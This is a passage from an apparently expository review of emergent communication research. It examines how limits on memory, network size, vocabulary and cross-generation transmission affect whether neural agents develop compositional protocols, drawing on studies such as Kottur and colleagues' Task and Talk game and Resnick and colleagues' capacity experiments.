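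Agents can give general descriptions without building messages from parts. They need a further reason to do that, such as a large number of concepts or a supply of new ones, and even then the parts may not be visible. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), a sender inferred a rule from worked examples, such as recolouring or rotating a grid, and described it in eight symbols. The receiver had to apply the rule to a new grid without seeing the examples, so only a general description would work. The agents practised single operations first, then pairs, then sequences of three. On new three-step rules, they got the entire grid right 16 per cent of the time when the sender learned from reward alone and 19 per cent when it learned from the receiver's gradient. A channel without discrete symbols also reached 19 per cent, so using discrete symbols was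 not the main obstacle.

Yet topsim was low and posdis was close to zero. The message for a pair of operations contained the sender's usual message for one of them in only 4 per cent of cases when trained with reward and 2 per cent when trained with gradients, against about 1 per cent by chance. When the reward-trained sender was given all the rules at once, it sent nearly the same message for everything. Capone, like Carmeli and colleagues, introduced the basic elements before their combinations, but Capone's sender had no codebook with one word per element and could arrange its symbols freely. The two tasks differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the visible reuse in Carmeli and colleagues' protocols came from the codebook and the fixed message length.

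## Why would limited memory favour compositional protocols?

A compositional protocol can take up less memory than a holistic one, even if agents never meet a new combination. If objects have n attributes with v values each, there are vⁿ possible objects, and a holistic protocol needs an entry for every one. A compositional protocol needs an entry for each value of each attribute, or nv entries, plus a rule for combining them. For example, if objects have six attributes with ten values each, an agent with room for 60 entries and the rule could describe all one million objects compositionally, but could name only 60 of them holistically.

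How much memory a compositional protocol saves depends on the size of the world. In Stumpf's example of a lion and a zebra that can each run or sleep, both kinds of protocol need four entries. For the nine coloured shapes, the holistic protocol needs nine entries and the compositional one needs six. Each further attribute with v values multiplies the size of the holistic table by v but adds only v entries to the compositional one, so the gap grows quickly.

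### Less memory, longer messages

Resnick and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with five colours and five shapes. A holistic protocol needs 25 entries and a compositional one needs 10, but the compositional protocol needs longer messages if the agents can send only 0s and 1s. Five bits are enough for the holistic protocol, because they allow 32 different messages and there are only 25 objects. A compositional protocol that keeps colour and shape in separate parts of the message needs six bits, three for each, because two bits can distinguish only four values.

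The extra bit comes from rounding up. Three bits can name eight colours, but there are only five, so three patterns go unused. With four colours and four shapes, both protocols need four bits. The overhead also disappears if the vocabulary has one symbol for each value, as it does for the nine coloured shapes. It is always less than one bit per attribute. With six attributes of ten values each, for example, a holistic protocol needs 20 bits and a compositional one needs 24.

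Another reason holistic names can be shorter is that agents can give the shortest ones to the objects they mention most. A compositional protocol that always states every attribute can't do this.

### From entries to description length

Counting entries ignores the rule for combining them, so it is fairer to compare the shortest complete descriptions of the two protocols. Resnick and colleagues take a step towards this by treating a language as a set of strings and asking how large a grammar must be to generate it. Their example has 60 basic symbols, ten for each of six attributes. One rule makes a string from six slots, and 60 more rules fill the slots with their symbols. The 61 rules and six slot names total 67 items and generate a million strings. They call a language compositional if it has more strings than its grammar has rules and slot names.

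By this count, the grammar for the nine coloured shapes has nine items: one rule that puts colour before shape, six rules for the values and two slot names. It is therefore no smaller than a list of the nine strings it generates. With five colours and five shapes, the grammar needs 13 items to generate 25 strings.

A grammar like this generates strings without pairing them with objects. The holistic and compositional protocols for the nine coloured shapes use the same nine messages, so one grammar generates the messages for both. To compare the protocols, we have to describe the pairings. Specifying one of the 362,880 one-to-one pairings takes log₂ 362,880, or 18.5 bits, compared with 6.2 bits for one of the 72 compositional pairings. The table extends the calculation to other worlds, where v is the number of symbols in the vocabulary and n is the number of symbols in each message.

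| World | Holistic entries | Compositional entries | Bits to specify any one-to-one pairing | Bits to specify a compositional pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attributes, 2 values | 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 3 |
| 2 attributes, 3 values | 9 | 6 | 18.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 attributes, 5 values | 25 | 10 | 84 | 15 |
| 2 attributes, 10 values | 100 | 20 | 525 | 45 |
| 6 attributes, 10 values | 1,000,000 | 60 | 18.5 million | 140 |

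The last column leaves out the rule that each position stands for one attribute. An agent stores that rule only once, however many values there are, so it adds noticeably to the memory needed in the smallest worlds but hardly at all in the largest. Carcassi's rule for quantity words saves memory in the same way.

### Compositionality as compression

*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) defines compositionality in terms of description length. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A million zeros have a low K because a very short program can print them. K is much higher for a million random digits, since the program has to contain the digits themselves.

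Let Z be a list of meanings and W the list of messages that go with them. The compositionality of the protocol is

C = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

The numerator is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the meanings with no input. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that reproduces them given the messages as input. The second program must contain the rules for interpreting messages and corrections for the cases where those rules fail. The score is high when there is a lot to express and a short set of rules is enough to recover it from the messages.

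For example, a list of 64 objects, each with two attributes of eight possible values, takes 384 bits at six bits per object. A program that interprets a holistic protocol needs a table with a six-bit entry for each of the 64 messages, which is also 384 bits, so the protocol scores 1. For a compositional protocol, the program needs two tables of eight three-bit entries each, or 48 bits in total. If we ignore the few lines of program around the tables, the score is 384/48 = 8. A degenerate protocol scores 1, like the holistic one, because a message that never changes doesn't help reproduce the list.

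The definition allows degrees between these extremes. Elmoznino and colleagues constructed languages with a vocabulary of ten words and sentences of 16 words. In each language, a table gives the meaning of each word or group of words. If every word has its own meaning, the table holds 40 numbers. If words have meanings only in pairs, it holds 800, and if they have meanings only in groups of four, it holds 160,000. The score falls as the groups get larger.

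No procedure can compute K exactly in general, so researchers have to estimate it. Elmoznino and colleagues did this for agents' protocols with prequential coding. A fresh neural network receives a message and assigns a probability to each possible object. The number of bits needed to encode the right object is −log₂ of the probability the network gave it. This is six bits if the network gave 64 objects equal probability, one bit if it gave the right object 50 per cent, and almost zero if it was nearly certain of the right object. After every 50 examples, the network trains on the right answers before it receives more messages. The total number of bits is the estimate of K(Z | W). If the protocol is compositional, the network soon predicts objects it hasn't yet been trained on, so the number of bits per object drops early. If the protocol is holistic, each new object still takes the full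 number of bits.

By this method, a protocol is compressible to the extent that a learner who has seen part of it can work out the rest. Limited memory and the need to generalise therefore favour much the same protocols, though for different reasons. Elmoznino and colleagues expect high scores to go with better generalisation to new combinations, but they did not test this.

Researchers compared two ways of training agents on a referential game with 64 objects and two-symbol messages. One set of agents trained in the ordinary way. The researchers periodically reset the other set and trained the new agents on the previous generation's messages before they played. The ordinary protocols scored 1, the lowest possible score, and the protocols that had passed through several generations scored higher. Topographic similarity was also higher for the protocols that had passed through several generations.

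Elmoznino and colleagues' conclusion that the ordinary protocols were entirely arbitrary is too strong, because prequential coding gives only an upper limit on K(Z | W). The true score could be higher than 1 if the protocols had a pattern that this network was slow to learn. In a follow-up, *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to data that come without separate meanings. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much such scores depend on the compression method.

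The follow-up also uses a programming example to show when reuse saves space. If a block of code occurs once in each of two programs, turning it into a function shortens neither. If someone joins the programs, the block occurs twice, and a function may then shorten the code. Similarly, a word for "blue" saves memory only if enough different objects are blue.

Resetting the agents changed who had to learn the language and what they learned it from. The comparison between the two sets of agents did not test how much each agent could store, so it doesn't show that limited memory produces compressible protocols.

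### Four kinds of limit

"Memory" and "capacity" refer to several things in this literature. Resnick and colleagues, for example, count both agents without memory and agents with a minimal vocabulary as cases of reduced model capacity. It is better to distinguish what an agent remembers within a conversation, how much its network can store, how many messages are available, and how many examples a new learner sees. The storage argument applies directly only to network storage.

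An agent that forgets the earlier turns of a conversation still has all its weights, so it can store as many names as before, but it can no longer let a symbol's meaning depend on an earlier turn. This may make its use of symbols more consistent, but it doesn't make a holistic protocol harder to store.

How much a network can store depends on its weights, or parameters. Resnick and colleagues estimate that a lookup table needs a number of parameters proportional to the number of objects times the message length. A million objects and 20-bit messages would require on the order of 20 million parameters. They have no comparable estimate for a compositional protocol, because nobody knows how to work out from a network's number of parameters how large a grammar it can hold.

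A limit on the number of messages can work against compositional protocols. With five colours and five shapes, five-bit messages are enough for a holistic protocol but not for one that gives each attribute its own bits. One-symbol messages rule out compositional protocols. The networks in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) name relatives with a single symbol, so they could not develop anything like the "grand-" in "grandmother". *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) has the same restriction, and also fixes the vocabulary size in advance, as is common. A small vocabulary combined with longer messages forces agents to reuse symbols, but they can do this without giving the symbols meanings, as the holistic protocol for the nine coloured shapes does with a, b and c.

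The study of kinship terms measures complexity as the mutual information between objects and words, rather than as description length. For the nine coloured shapes, this is 3.17 bits for both the holistic and the compositional protocol, 1.58 bits for a protocol that gives only the colour, and zero for the degenerate one. Pressure to reduce this kind of complexity therefore encourages agents to use the same word for different objects, but doesn't favour a compositional protocol over a holistic one.

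A new learner who sees few examples faces a generalisation pressure rather than a memory limit, because it has to produce messages for objects it has not heard described. Even with unlimited storage, it can't know the holistic name of an object that nobody has named in its presence.

Plotkin and Nowak's model includes both a lack of examples and forgetting. A population can keep at most bq separate words, where b is the number of chances to learn a word in a lifetime and q is the probability of remembering it. The model doesn't limit how many words one person can hold. In many languages, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, where the second most common word is half as frequent as the first and the third is a third as frequent. If word frequencies in the model follow this law and q is 0.1, keeping 100 words takes about 5,000 chances per lifetime, and keeping 10,000 takes about a million.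 The rarest words disappear first, which puts separate names for combinations at a disadvantage.

Experiments can separate some of these limits. *From Signals to Structure* (2026), a study of language-model agents, varies the agents' memory design and the channel capacity separately.

### Why saving memory is not enough

Memory pressure alone would lead agents to a degenerate, useless protocol, because an agent that sends "aa" for everything has only one message to remember. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) describes compositional structure as the result of a trade-off. A language would become holistic without pressure to be simple and learnable, and degenerate without pressure to tell meanings apart. The paper attributes this account to Simon Kirby and colleagues, whose 2015 work treated compression and communication as competing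 pressures.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose agents score 1 point for each success and lose a fixed amount for every entry they keep in memory. The table gives the number of entries and the success rates for the nine coloured shapes.

| Protocol | Entries | Success in a reconstruction game | Success with one random distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | 1 | 11% | 50% |
| Colour only | 3 | 33% | 87.5% |
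| Compositional | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Holistic | 9 | 100% | 100% |

If each entry carries any penalty, the compositional protocol does better than the holistic one. In the reconstruction game, it also does better than the degenerate and colour-only protocols until the penalty reaches about 0.18 per entry, when the degenerate protocol overtakes it. In the referential game, the colour-only protocol overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 per entry. The same shortage of memory can therefore produce a compositional protocol in a demanding game and a partly degenerate one in an easy game.

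Limited memory favours the compositional protocol because it describes the same nine objects with fewer entries. The main difference from the generalisation explanation is that this advantage does not depend on new objects, since the agents have practised on all nine.

### Do neural networks run short of storage?

The calculation assumes that an agent benefits from storing fewer entries. A network with storage to spare may not benefit, and the compositional protocol then loses its advantage over the holistic one. The advantage depends on how much storage an agent has relative to the number of objects it meets. A network that trains on 10,000 objects out of a million has to store only 10,000 names to succeed in training.

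Resnick and colleagues proposed that compositional protocols should appear within a range of network sizes, where a network has enough parameters to hold the grammar but too few to memorise the training examples. Their experiments supported the lower limit but did not confirm the upper one, although *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports both as established.

Galke and colleagues argue that neural agents behave differently from people because the agents lack memory limits. People can't remember a large holistic language, so they benefit from one with reusable parts. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than they need, enough to memorise even the peculiarities of each sender's language. On this view, the usual simulations lack the pressure that makes compositional structure useful.

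They use this to account for two mismatches. The first is that neural agents can generalise without protocols that score as compositional. The second is that Raviv and colleagues found that larger groups of people develop more structured languages, but simply adding neural agents to a group generally hasn't had this effect. Memory could explain the difference. If every partner had a different name for each of the 23 scenes in Raviv and colleagues' experiment, a person would have to remember 69 names in a group of four and 161 in a group of eight. People therefore have good reason to settle on a transparent shared system, whereas a large network can store all 161 names.

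Galke and colleagues suggest two upper limits on a network's capacity. The first is that the network should be too small to memorise a separate message for every meaning from every agent, which follows directly from the storage argument. The second is that its capacity should be smaller than the channel capacity, so that agents have to reuse parts of messages. This second limit is harder to justify, because a network only has to store the messages it uses, however many others are possible. Agents can also reuse a symbol without giving it the same meaning each time.

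Networks might favour short descriptions even when they have spare capacity. Elmoznino and colleagues cite evidence that large trained networks tend to find surprisingly simple solutions. But their own ordinary agents developed protocols with no measurable compression, so any such tendency was too weak to produce a compositional protocol in that game.

The mismatches may also have causes other than memory limits. Galke and colleagues report a 2022 study by Mathieu Rita and others in which larger groups of neural agents did develop more structured languages once the agents learned at different speeds. Galke and colleagues also suggest that roles could matter, since people take turns as sender and receiver while most neural agents keep one role. For generalisation, there is no mismatch for memory limits to explain if the 2024 review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*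 is right that people and neural agents never really differed.

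## Do limits on memory, network size and vocabulary make neural agents compositional?

Limits on vocabulary and memory have produced compositional protocols in small neural networks, mainly because they left the agents few other ways to succeed. Limits on network size have had less effect, because even networks large enough to memorise their training objects usually didn't.

### The Task and Talk game

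In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) designed a game called Task and Talk, in which two agents hold a short conversation about one of 64 objects. Each object has a colour, a shape and a style (dotted, filled, dashed or solid), with four possible values for each. Only the answerer sees the object. The questioner's task is to find out two of the attributes in a given order, such as shape and then colour. There are six possible tasks, and the answerer doesn't know which one the questioner has.

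The questioner sends one symbol, the answerer replies with one, and they repeat this once. The questioner then names the two values. Both agents earn 1 if both values are right and lose 10 otherwise, and they learn by REINFORCE. Kottur and colleagues trained them on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest, in three settings. The agents got every training object right in all three. The table shows how they did on new objects. Random guessing would get both values right 6 per cent of the time and at least one right 44 per cent of the time.

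| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Both values right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | Wiped | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers to identify the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. Kottur and colleagues compare this to a codebook with no entries for new objects, but the comparison is a little too strong. The questioner got about 53 per cent of individual values right on new objects, against 25 per cent for guessing, so the protocol must have had some regularity.

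In the second setting, the questioner had one symbol for each attribute and the answerer had one for each value. The agents did not use this vocabulary compositionally, although it seems naturally suited to a compositional protocol. The questioner's first symbol indicated the pair of attributes it wanted, in either order: X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style. Its second symbol followed no consistent pattern. The answerer then used its two answers jointly to identify one of 16 pairs of values.

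If the questioner has sent Y, a first answer of 5 might mean that the object is a red circle, a green star, a blue square or a purple triangle, and the second answer would identify which. The second answer has no meaning of its own, because the same symbol would pick out something else after a different first answer.

### Why wiping the answerer's memory works

An answerer can use such a code only if it remembers the first round. It is a recurrent network, so its internal state carries the first question and answer into the second round. It can therefore answer the same question about the same object differently in different rounds.

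In the third setting, Kottur and colleagues reset this state each round. In the second round, the answerer had only the object and the latest question, so it had to treat X the same way whether X came first or second. They also cut its vocabulary to four symbols. The agents then developed the following protocol.

| Answer | After X (colour) | After Y (shape) | After Z (style) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | triangle | dotted |
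| 2 | purple | square | filled |
| 3 | green | circle | dashed |
| 4 | red | star | solid |

Suppose the object is a red filled square and the task is shape, then colour. The questioner sends Y to ask for the shape, and the answerer replies 2, for square. The questioner sends X to ask for the colour, and the answerer replies 4, for red. The questioner then reports "square, red". When the task is colour, then shape, the questioner still asks for the shape first but reverses the values in its report. On new objects, the questioner usually asked the right questions, and most errors came from the answerer.

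Each answer still has three meanings, and the question determines which one applies. The protocol is no less compositional for this, because the receiver can interpret each part without knowing the value that another part conveys. The compositional code for the nine coloured shapes also gives "a" two meanings, red in first place and circle in second.

With three questions, four answers and no memory, the agents have almost no alternative to a compositional protocol. Two answers allow 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, exactly as many as there are pairs of colour and shape. If the questioner uses questions X and Y to find out colour and shape, each combination of answers has to stand for one pair, so the answers can't vary with style. If it also uses X when finding out colour and style, the answers to X can't vary with shape either, so they can depend only on colour.

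This argument doesn't apply to an answerer with memory, because its answer to X can depend on the earlier question. It also doesn't apply to an answerer with 12 symbols, even without memory, because it has more combinations than it needs. Kottur and colleagues' third result therefore shows that agents can find a compositional protocol when the game rules out nearly all others, but not that agents with limited memory tend to develop one when other protocols would also work. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues add that restrictions of this kind seem at odds with the capacity of human memory.

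### Memory or vocabulary?

The third setting removed memory and shrank the vocabulary together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The test was also small. The published percentages fit 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, the total that 13 objects with six tasks each would give. The larger reconstruction games showed that agents trained on so few objects often generalise badly whatever their limits.

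Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, reran the game with the missing combinations. They gave the agents either 64 symbols each or the minimal vocabulary of three questions and four answers, and tested each vocabulary with and without the answerer's memory. They ran each version 16 times because they had found that results varied considerably between runs and between test sets. The original paper doesn't report this variation.

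Cogswell and colleagues also made the test harder by holding out every object with certain pairs of values, such as all the green dotted ones. In the original version, an agent might have one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled", and could pass by combining the two to describe a new red filled triangle, without having separate words for red, triangle and filled.

When a single questioner trained with a single answerer, wiping the answerer's memory made no difference. In populations of agents, wiping the memory helped a little with the minimal vocabulary and hurt a little with 64 symbols. The minimal vocabulary without memory still gave the best results overall, as in the original experiment. Since memory made so little difference, most of that advantage probably came from the vocabulary.

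We would expect memory not to matter with 64 symbols, because the answerer can name the whole object in one answer. With four symbols, it is more surprising that wiping memory didn't help single pairs of agents, since it should stop the answerer from using its two answers jointly. One possible reason is that the harder test holds out all green dotted objects, so the agents no longer have to tell apart all 16 pairs of colour and style in training. The answers about colour and style can then form more combinations than the agents need.

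Cogswell and colleagues also trained five questioners and five answerers in randomly chosen pairs, and periodically replaced one of each with an untrained network. These populations did better on new combinations than both populations without replacement and single pairs, with either vocabulary and with or without memory. Accuracy rose from 13 per cent to 46 per cent in the best configuration. It made little difference whether the researchers replaced the oldest, the worst or random agents.

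Simply having several partners usually helped too, but the difference was clear only when the answerer kept its memory. Replacement doesn't reduce what any agent can store or send, so its benefit can't come from a limit on memory or vocabulary.

### Network size

Resnick and colleagues tested the storage argument more directly by varying the size of the networks from about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters. They used a reconstruction game in which objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, giving a million possible objects. Messages were strings of 19 to 25 bits. For each combination of message length and network size, the researchers trained ten pairs of networks with different random starting weights. Every test object contained two values that had never occurred together in training.

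Any protocol that gives each object its own message needs at least 20 bits, and one that gives each attribute its own bits needs 24, four for each of the six attributes.

Between these limits, some attributes have to share bits. Encoded together, two attributes (100 combinations) need seven bits instead of eight, and three (1,000 combinations) need ten instead of 12. The table shows how far a protocol can separate the attributes at each length.

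| Bits | Possible messages | Most separate arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 524,288 | None, because there are too few messages |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | Two groups of three attributes |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | Three pairs |
| 22 | 4,194,304 | Two pairs and two single attributes |
| 23 | 8,388,608 | One pair and four single attributes |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | Six single attributes |

The results supported the lower limit on network size that Resnick and colleagues had predicted. Networks with 72,400 parameters or more could learn a perfectly compositional protocol with 24-bit messages. Smaller networks needed longer messages than larger ones, and the smallest succeeded only when messages were long enough to give each attribute its own bits. Resnick and colleagues conclude that compositional protocols take up less of a network's capacity. These results are the experiments' best evidence for the storage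 argument, though shorter messages may also be harder to learn for other reasons, and small networks may be worse at learning in general.

Networks that could learn a protocol didn't always do so. Some with up to about 366,000 parameters did poorly on the test objects even with messages of 22 bits or more, while larger ones nearly always did well. A second network design had a similar minimum number of parameters but needed longer messages, so the limits depend on the architecture as well as the number of parameters.

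The experiments didn't find the predicted upper limit on network size, above which networks should memorise the training objects. One pair of networks in the 971,400-parameter class did memorise them, as the hypothesis predicts for large networks. With 24-bit messages, it got every training object right and every validation object wrong, and its protocol wasn't compositional. A few other pairs with 23- or 24-bit messages also overfitted, but they were exceptions. The largest networks, with 1.5 million parameters, showed no general tendency to memorise.

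Resnick and colleagues suggest that their networks may have been too small to memorise everything, or may have been biased towards compositional protocols. They also suggest that the large number of training examples almost forced the networks to generalise. The networks seem unlikely to have been too small to memorise the training objects, because one pair did memorise them, while others of the same size generalised.

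Results from a smaller version of the game also count against it. With four attributes there are only 10,000 objects, and 14-bit messages are enough to tell them apart. Resnick and colleagues' rough estimate, which multiplies the number of objects by the message length, implies that a complete lookup table would need about 140,000 parameters. They tested networks with up to 1.7 million and still found no upper limit. The estimate omits an unknown constant, but the largest of these networks probably had more than enough parameters to store the table.

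Bailey and colleagues suggest that a compositional protocol may sometimes be easier to learn than a list of arbitrary names, even for a network that could store the list. If so, having room to memorise the names does not make a network likely to do so. On this account, agents seem to build messages from parts because they learn that kind of protocol first, rather than because they have no room for separate names, as in the storage argument.

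These results have had little independent testing. *Compositionality and Capacity in Emergent Languages*, by Gupta, Resnick and colleagues, reports the same experiments in a shorter form, so it isn't a replication. A 2026 survey by Bailey and colleagues still relies on Resnick and colleagues' experiments for the effect of network size. Larger agents remain rare. Bailey and colleagues estimated the size of the senders in the studies they surveyed, largely by running the published code, and found that most have fewer than 5.6 million parameters, the size of a vision network designed for mobile phones.

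### Few symbols or few messages?

A small vocabulary does not necessarily limit agents to a small number of messages. Resnick and colleagues' agents had only two symbols, but with 24 positions they could send nearly 17 million messages. In Task and Talk, the conversation always had two answers, so cutting the answerer's vocabulary from 64 symbols to 12 and then four also cut the number of possible answer sequences from 4,096 to 144 and then 16. With 12 symbols, the answerer could still have given each of the 64 objects its own pair of answers.

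Bailey and colleagues report a study by Denamganaï and Walker (2020) that tested limits on message length and vocabulary size separately. Allowing longer messages made protocols more compositional, while enlarging the vocabulary generally made them less so. Both changes increase the number of possible messages, so that number can't explain why their effects differed.

A likely reason is that longer messages give each attribute its own position, while a larger vocabulary lets a sender put several attributes into one symbol. With ten colours and ten shapes, for instance, a sender with ten symbols needs two positions to name an object, but a sender with 100 symbols needs only one.

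Agents also seem to need more messages than there are objects. In principle 20 bits are enough, but all of Resnick and colleagues' networks failed with 20, and the researchers attributed the failure to the difficulty of learning. Success on new objects rose sharply starting at 22 bits, which gave about four times as many messages as objects.

Spare messages probably help because untrained senders choose messages almost at random. If there are as many messages as objects and each object gets a random one, only 37 per cent of objects have a message that no other object shares. With four times as many messages, 78 per cent do. The agents then have fewer shared messages to separate, and they can change one object's message without taking another's.

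But the extra messages also allow many more holistic protocols, as a third symbol did for the nine coloured shapes, so compositional protocols are heavily outnumbered. Having too few possible messages, however, can stop agents from learning any successful protocol. This is a reason to restrict the vocabulary and lengthen the messages, which keeps the number of possible messages high.

The 22-bit results also show that a protocol can handle new combinations without separate bits for every attribute. With 22 bits, at least some attributes have to share, yet most of the larger networks did well on the test objects. A protocol that combines two attributes in one group of bits can still describe a new pairing of two others. Elsewhere in the paper, Resnick and colleagues also tie high scores on new objects to 24 bits, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

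### Rewarding small vocabularies and short messages

Researchers can reward agents for using few symbols instead of imposing a hard limit on vocabulary. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) did this in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, using a simulated two-dimensional world. Each agent has a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark. Agents can send a symbol at every step while they move, and they all share one reward.

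Mordatch and Abbeel allowed 20 symbols. When they tried a smaller limit, learning got stuck and the agents used the same symbol for different concepts. They therefore kept the limit at 20 and added a reward for using symbols that were already common. The agents treat the next symbol as if it came from a process in which popular symbols become more popular:

p(cₖ) = nₖ / (α + n − 1)

Here nₖ is the number of times agents have sent symbol k, n is the total number of symbols sent, and α allows for new symbols. Each time an agent sends symbol k, the reward changes by log p(cₖ), which is always negative but closer to zero for common symbols. If a population uses 20 symbols equally often, sending one lowers the reward by about 3.0, compared with about 1.4 if it uses only four.

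The agents used many symbols early in training and then settled on a smaller set. They had separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and other agents, so a message might consist of the symbols for "go to", "red" and "blue agent". "Go to" usually came first in the simplest version, because the receiver could start moving before it knew the destination. If there was only one landmark or one kind of action, the agents didn't develop a symbol for it.

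Mordatch and Abbeel give no figures for agents trained without the vocabulary reward, so its contribution is hard to tell. They also credit the variety of tasks. In simple situations, one symbol is enough to convey whatever isn't clear from the context, and agents can then reuse that symbol in more complicated situations.

The reward doesn't always favour a compositional protocol either. With two actions and three landmarks, there are six equally common goals. If each goal has its own holistic name, the penalty is log 6, or about 1.8, per goal. A compositional protocol needs only five symbols, with an average penalty of about 1.6 each, but the agent has to send two per goal, for a total of 3.2. The compositional protocol has the lower penalty only if agents send the same number of symbols under both protocols, for instance by repeating a holistic name.

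Rodríguez Luna and colleagues used a different penalty in their referential game with pictures:

penalty = −Σₜ log p(wₜ)

where wₜ is the symbol that the sender considers most likely at step t. The penalty is small when the sender is confident, which encourages it to rely on a few favourite symbols. The marker that ends a message is one of the symbols, so the penalty also encourages short messages. In the ordinary game, it cut the average message length from 11 symbols to 6.1 and the number of symbols in use from about 21 to 13. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 99 to 98 per cent.

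The agents had evidently been using more symbols than they needed, but shorter messages aren't necessarily more compositional. The penalty also made senders repeat symbols more often within a message, which they can do without giving any symbol a consistent meaning.

According to Bailey and colleagues, this penalty made Rodríguez Luna and colleagues' agents worse at describing new combinations, whereas Mordatch and Abbeel's reward made protocols more compositional. They suggest that the results differ because only Rodríguez Luna and colleagues pressed agents to keep messages short. This explanation fits Denamganaï and Walker's result. However, Mordatch and Abbeel also penalised agents for every utterance, so their agents had a reason to be brief too. The two studies also judged success differently. Mordatch and Abbeel inspected the symbols and tried new numbers of agents and landmarks, while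 Rodríguez Luna and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out combinations of colour and shape.

### Is a small vocabulary necessary?

Bailey and colleagues conclude that a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings is "clearly necessary" for compositionality to emerge. They call this constraint productivity pressure because it forces agents to express many meanings with few symbols. Their main evidence is Kottur and colleagues' experiment, and they also cite Mordatch and Abbeel's reward and Denamganaï and Walker's comparison as support.

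A vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings is easy to arrange but isn't sufficient for compositionality, and Bailey and colleagues don't claim that it is. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents had 100 symbols for 10,000 objects and often developed protocols with low compositionality scores. Kottur and colleagues' agents had 12 answer symbols for 64 objects and used them jointly.

The evidence does not clearly show that a small vocabulary is necessary. Kottur and colleagues' agents failed to develop a compositional protocol with 64 symbols, but that result comes from one game and one training method. Denamganaï and Walker found that larger vocabularies were generally harmful, not that they made a compositional protocol impossible. Mordatch and Abbeel had no comparison without the reward for keeping the vocabulary small.

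Cogswell and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Even with 64 symbols, enough to name every object, their agents handled new combinations better in populations with replacement than in populations without it. If more compositional protocols caused that improvement, as Cogswell and colleagues believe, a small vocabulary can't be the only source of pressure towards compositionality. But they didn't measure the structure of the messages directly in each setting, so a strict version of Bailey and colleagues' claim could still be true.

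The evidence suggests that agents are less likely to find a compositional protocol when a single symbol can name a whole object. A large vocabulary removes the need for such a protocol but does not rule it out. An agent with nine symbols could name each of the nine coloured shapes with one symbol, but if its messages have two positions, it could instead use three symbols for colour and three for shape.

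A direct test would vary the vocabulary size while keeping the number of possible messages the same. Ten symbols in six positions, 100 symbols in three positions and 1,000 symbols in two positions each give a million possible messages. In a world of 1,000 objects with three attributes of ten values each, all three vocabularies would provide enough messages, but only the 1,000-symbol vocabulary could give every object its own symbol.

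## Why does passing a language to new learners favour compositional structure?

In most of the games described so far, the agents that invented a protocol also kept using it. With human languages, each generation learns from people who learned the same way. Researchers call this process iterated learning, and many argue that it can turn a holistic protocol into a compositional one without anyone intending to improve it.

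### From one learner to the next

*Iterated Learning* (Smith, Kirby and Brighton, 2003) describes the simplest version, with one agent per generation. The first agent starts with some language, often a random name for each object. It produces messages for a random selection of objects, and the second agent learns from these object-message pairs. The second agent then produces messages for a new random selection, which usually includes objects it has never heard described. For these it can extend a pattern it has noticed or, as Brighton explains in *Compositionality, Linguistic Evolution, and Induction by Minimum Description Length*, invent a message. The third agent learns from the second agent's messages, and so on.

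The transmission bottleneck is the limit on how much of the language each learner observes. It restricts how many separate names a learner can acquire, as a small memory would, and forces the learner to generalise. The need to generalise persists even in a small world, because most of the language is new to each learner.

Smith and colleagues argue that languages may have structure because children hear only limited evidence of them, since a language lasts only if learners can reconstruct it from a sample. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky had treated this limited evidence as a puzzle, and argued that children learn so much from so little because they are born knowing the basic structure of language.

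### How much of a language survives?

Henry Brighton calculated the advantage of a compositional language in *Compositional syntax from cultural transmission* (2002), and Smith and colleagues give a shorter version. The calculation is easiest when every combination of n attributes with v values exists and is equally common. If a learner hears R random examples, the expected share of the language that it can reproduce is

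holistic: 1 − (1 − 1/vⁿ)ᴿ

compositional: (1 − (1 − 1/v)ᴿ)ⁿ

A learner can reproduce a holistic name only if it has heard it, and each example has a 1 in vⁿ chance of containing that name. To describe an object compositionally, the learner needs to have heard the word for each of its values, in any combination. With ten colours, ten shapes and 50 examples, the chance of never hearing the word for blue is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. The learner can therefore describe 99 per cent of objects compositionally but only 39 per cent holistically.

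The last column of the table gives relative stability, Smith and colleagues' term for the compositional share divided by the sum of the two shares. A value of 0.5 means that neither kind of language has an advantage.

| World | Examples heard | Holistic language kept | Compositional language kept | Relative stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attributes, 3 values | 6 | 51% | 83% | 0.62 |
| 2 attributes, 10 values | 20 | 18% | 77% | 0.81 |
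| 2 attributes, 10 values | 50 | 39% | 99% | 0.71 |
| 2 attributes, 10 values | 500 | 99% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 6 attributes, 10 values | 50 | 0.005% | 97% | Over 0.99 |

Small differences accumulate over generations. In the third row, about 90 per cent of the original compositional messages would still be in use after ten generations, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 of the holistic ones.

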